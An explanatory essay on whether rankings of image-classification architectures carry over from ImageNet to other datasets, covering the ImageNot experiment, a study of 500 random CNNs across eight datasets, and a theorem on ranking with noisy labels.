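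To work out how much each of the five features contributed to an accuracy drop, researchers would have to change them separately. Each feature can stay or change, which gives 32 combinations, and changing one could matter more when another has changed too. Salaudeen and Hardt avoided testing these combinations by changing all five features at once, but their result would have been hard to interpret if the models' ranking had changed.

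ImageNot keeps ImageNet's use of WordNet nouns as classes, one label per image and the web as a source, although *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from Hardt's own Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes it as "matching only [ImageNet's] scale and number of classes". A design that suits web photographs in general could therefore lead on both datasets and still lose its lead on images from camera traps or of retinas, as many ImageNet models did on the six practical datasets.

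### How surprising the matching order is

Nine designs can be ranked in 9! = 362,880 orders. If all were equally likely on ImageNot, an exact match would be very unlikely.

The possible rankings were never equally likely, and a prediction based on the models' age and size would already get much of the ranking right. Few people would have expected AlexNet, from 2012, to beat ConvNeXt on any large set of photographs. Size matters as well as age: MobileNet V3 is newer than ResNet-152 but ranks below it, and MobileNet is a small network designed for phones.

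The order of the near-tied models remains uncertain. Salaudeen and Hardt say that EfficientNet V2 and ConvNeXt have very similar accuracies on ImageNet, as do ResNet-152 and DenseNet-161. Inception V3 is between the last two. If the rest of the order were certain in advance, there would be 2 ways to order the first pair and 6 ways to order the other three models. That makes 12 possible rankings, so the probability of a match by luck would be 1 in 12. The true probability is between the two extremes, and probably much closer to 1 in 12.

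ImageNot's test set has 100 images per class, which is enough to separate designs with similar accuracy. At 60% accuracy, the margin of error from sampling is about 0.3 points either way. But accuracy also varies randomly between training runs, and Salaudeen and Hardt describe restarts for CIFAR-10 but not for ImageNot, so a different random start could reverse one of the near-ties.

The choice of designs is a more serious limit. All nine are famous because they did well on ImageNet, and Salaudeen and Hardt judged a design's impact by how many software libraries offer it. The nine therefore exclude designs that researchers tried on ImageNet and abandoned, some of which might have done best on ImageNot. The experiment supports the claim that a community working on ImageNot would have recognised these nine steps as progress, but it doesn't show whether that community would have found something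 better that ImageNet users overlooked.

### Five hundred random designs

One way around this is to pick designs at random. Tuggener, Schmidhuber and Stadelmann (2021), in *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?*, drew 500 convolutional networks from a large family of designs. Each network has four stages, each with its own depth, width and two other settings. All 500 need about the same amount of computing per image, so none could perform better just by being bigger.

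They trained all 500 networks from scratch on ImageNet and on eight other datasets, using one simple recipe. The table shows how well the networks' order on each dataset agreed with their order on ImageNet. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 no relationship and −1 the reverse order. The last column repeats the comparison with ImageNet reduced to a similar number of classes.

| Dataset | Classes | Rank correlation with ImageNet | With a smaller ImageNet |
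|---|---|---|---|
| Beetles in a museum collection | 291 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Skin lesions | 7 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Coral reefs | 9 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Cracks in concrete | 2 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | −0.10 | 0.45 |
| Landscapes and street scenes | 6 | −0.38 | 0.19 |
| Power lines | 2 | −0.44 | 0.29 |

The average correlation is 0.19. For datasets with a negative correlation, Tuggener and colleagues conclude that choosing a design by its ImageNet score is worse than choosing at random. The images of concrete are uninformative because nearly every network classifies more than 99.5% of them correctly.

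The number of classes seems to explain much of the variation. Tuggener and colleagues tested this by deleting random classes from ImageNet. The networks' order was almost the same as on the full dataset when 100 classes were left, but practically unrelated when only two were. Because deleting classes also removes images, they made a control dataset with all 1,000 classes but only ten images of each. The networks' order on this control matched their order on the three datasets with negative correlations only slightly better than their order on full ImageNet did, whereas their order on ImageNet with ten classes matched it much better. The number of classes therefore mattered more than the amount of data.

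A two-class version of ImageNet keeps the original photographs, sources and annotation, yet the ranking of designs disappears. Sharing those features is evidently not enough to keep a ranking stable, and ImageNot suggests that it isn't necessary either. But part of the lost correlation may be noise. If the researchers tested on the usual 50 validation images per class, two classes give only 100 test images, and an error rate measured on 100 images can be off by up to about eight points.

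Network depth is part of the explanation. On the full ImageNet, deeper networks made slightly fewer errors (a correlation of −0.21 between depth and error), but with five classes they made more (0.51). They also made more errors on the power-line and scene datasets, where the best networks were shallow. Overfitting does not explain this, even though those two datasets have only 8,000 and 25,000 images, because the deeper networks also did worse on their own training images. They may have been harder to train in the time available.

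Short training is in fact the main worry about this study, as the networks had only 10 epochs on ImageNet and 20 to 30 on the other datasets. Tuggener and colleagues checked it in several ways:

- Training all 500 networks on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs instead of 30 brought the lowest error below 10%, from about 18%, but the correlation with ImageNet fell slightly further.
- On power lines and scenes, they trained the five best and five worst networks five times as long. The order mostly held, but networks from opposite ends of the ranking are the least likely to change places.
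- They trained two middling networks 250 times each on CIFAR-10. The results of the two hardly overlapped, so luck in training does not explain the differences between designs.

They also repeated the study starting from ImageNet weights. Correlations with ImageNet rose most on the datasets where those weights improved accuracy most, especially the scenes and power lines. This agrees with what Kornblith and colleagues found when they trained networks with and without ImageNet weights.

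Salaudeen and Hardt also trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch, so their results can be compared directly with these. Their nine famous designs kept their ImageNet order, within error bars, while the order of the 500 random designs showed no agreement with their ImageNet order. The dataset is the same, so the difference must come from the models or their training. The nine differ enormously in size and age, and each got 24 tuning runs. The 500 are rather small, all need the same amount of computing (ResNet-152 needs about 30 times as much), and were trained with one recipe. Large advances therefore seem to carry over from one dataset to another, while choices between equally large networks often don't.

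The beetle results support Salaudeen and Hardt. Pinned museum specimens look nothing like ImageNet's photographs, yet the 500 networks ranked in nearly the same order on both. With hundreds of classes, even a drastic change of content may leave the ranking unchanged. ImageNot has 1,000 classes, like ImageNet, so it does not vary the feature that Tuggener and colleagues found most disruptive to rankings. But matching the class count may not be enough to preserve the ranking, because CIFAR-100's correlation with a 100-class ImageNet was only 0.60.

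### Why noisy labels can still rank models

ImageNot's ranking depends on labels that nobody checked, but this matters less for ranking than one would think. Salaudeen and Hardt imagine two copies of a benchmark, each with a different share of its labels replaced by random ones. Accuracy would differ between the copies, although both test the same ability.

Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don’t Label Twice*, work out the theory for two classifiers and two classes. Suppose the better classifier's true accuracy is higher by ε, and each label is correct with probability q, which is above one half. Only images on which the classifiers disagree affect the comparison, and with two classes exactly one of them is then right. A correct label gives the point to the right classifier and a wrong label gives it to the other, so

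expected measured gap = qε − (1 − q)ε = (2q − 1)ε

With q = 0.8 and a true gap of one point, the measured gap averages 0.6 points. Noise shrinks the gap but does not change its sign, so with enough images the better classifier still scores higher.

The usual remedy for noise is to collect several labels per image and take a majority vote. Dorner and Hardt ask whether this is the best use of a fixed number of labels. With three votes per image, the label is correct with probability

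3q² − 2q³ = 3(0.64) − 2(0.512) = 0.896

and the measured gap grows from 0.6 to 0.79 points, a factor of 1.32. But the same budget now covers only a third as many images. Tripling the number of images reduces random error by a factor of √3, or 1.73, which is worth more. Dorner and Hardt prove that one label per image is best for any large enough budget, and a computer search through billions of smaller cases found no exception.

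The theorem only partly supports ImageNot. It covers two classes rather than 1,000, though the calculation with 30% random labels suggests that something similar holds for 1,000. It also covers only the test labels, for classifiers that are already trained, but ImageNot's training labels are noisy too, and some designs may learn from noisy labels better than others.

A more important condition is that errors must not favour the worse classifier. Dorner and Hardt give the example of a classifier that trained on part of the test set. Errors in captions could also violate the condition, because they are not random. If captions regularly use a class's name to mean a brand, both the training and the test images will show the brand's products, and a network will score higher by learning the mistake. It is unknown whether that helps the better designs or the worse ones.

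Beyer and colleagues corrected ImageNet's labels and found that several models agreed with the corrected labels more often than the original labels did. When models are this good, a higher score on the original labels may reflect skill at predicting the annotators' habits. ImageNet's best models are probably still far from this point, but the makers of a future benchmark with uncorrected labels would need to check a sample by hand from time to time.

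### How the result has been used in 2026

The paper appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, and Freiesleben and Zezulka rely on it in an article that *Philosophy of Science* accepted in August. They treat benchmarks like psychological tests, whose scores support a conclusion only when combined with explicit assumptions. Concluding from ImageNet scores that image classification has progressed requires three inferences: from the test images to similar images, from similar images to other benchmarks, and from those benchmarks to the task in general.

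ImageNot bears on whether ImageNet results carry over to other benchmarks. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that accuracies do not carry over but rankings do, and they agree with Salaudeen and Hardt that this is enough to track engineering progress. They cite ImageNot, which they describe with the six designs of its first version, and the close agreement that Kornblith and colleagues found across 16 networks. But that agreement was near-perfect only when the networks kept their ImageNet weights.

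Freiesleben and Zezulka do not cite Tuggener and colleagues, whose results are the most direct evidence against a general claim about rankings. They say the claim covers essentially every form of image classification, which includes skin lesions and power lines. Their method also requires evidence on both sides and a narrower conclusion where the evidence is mixed. On the present evidence, that conclusion would be that large advances on ImageNet carry over to other web images with many classes.

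Training Tuggener and colleagues' 500 small networks on ImageNet, once with all 1,000 classes and once with ten, could test this further. It would take fairly little compute, since all 7,500 of their training runs took 85 GPU-days.
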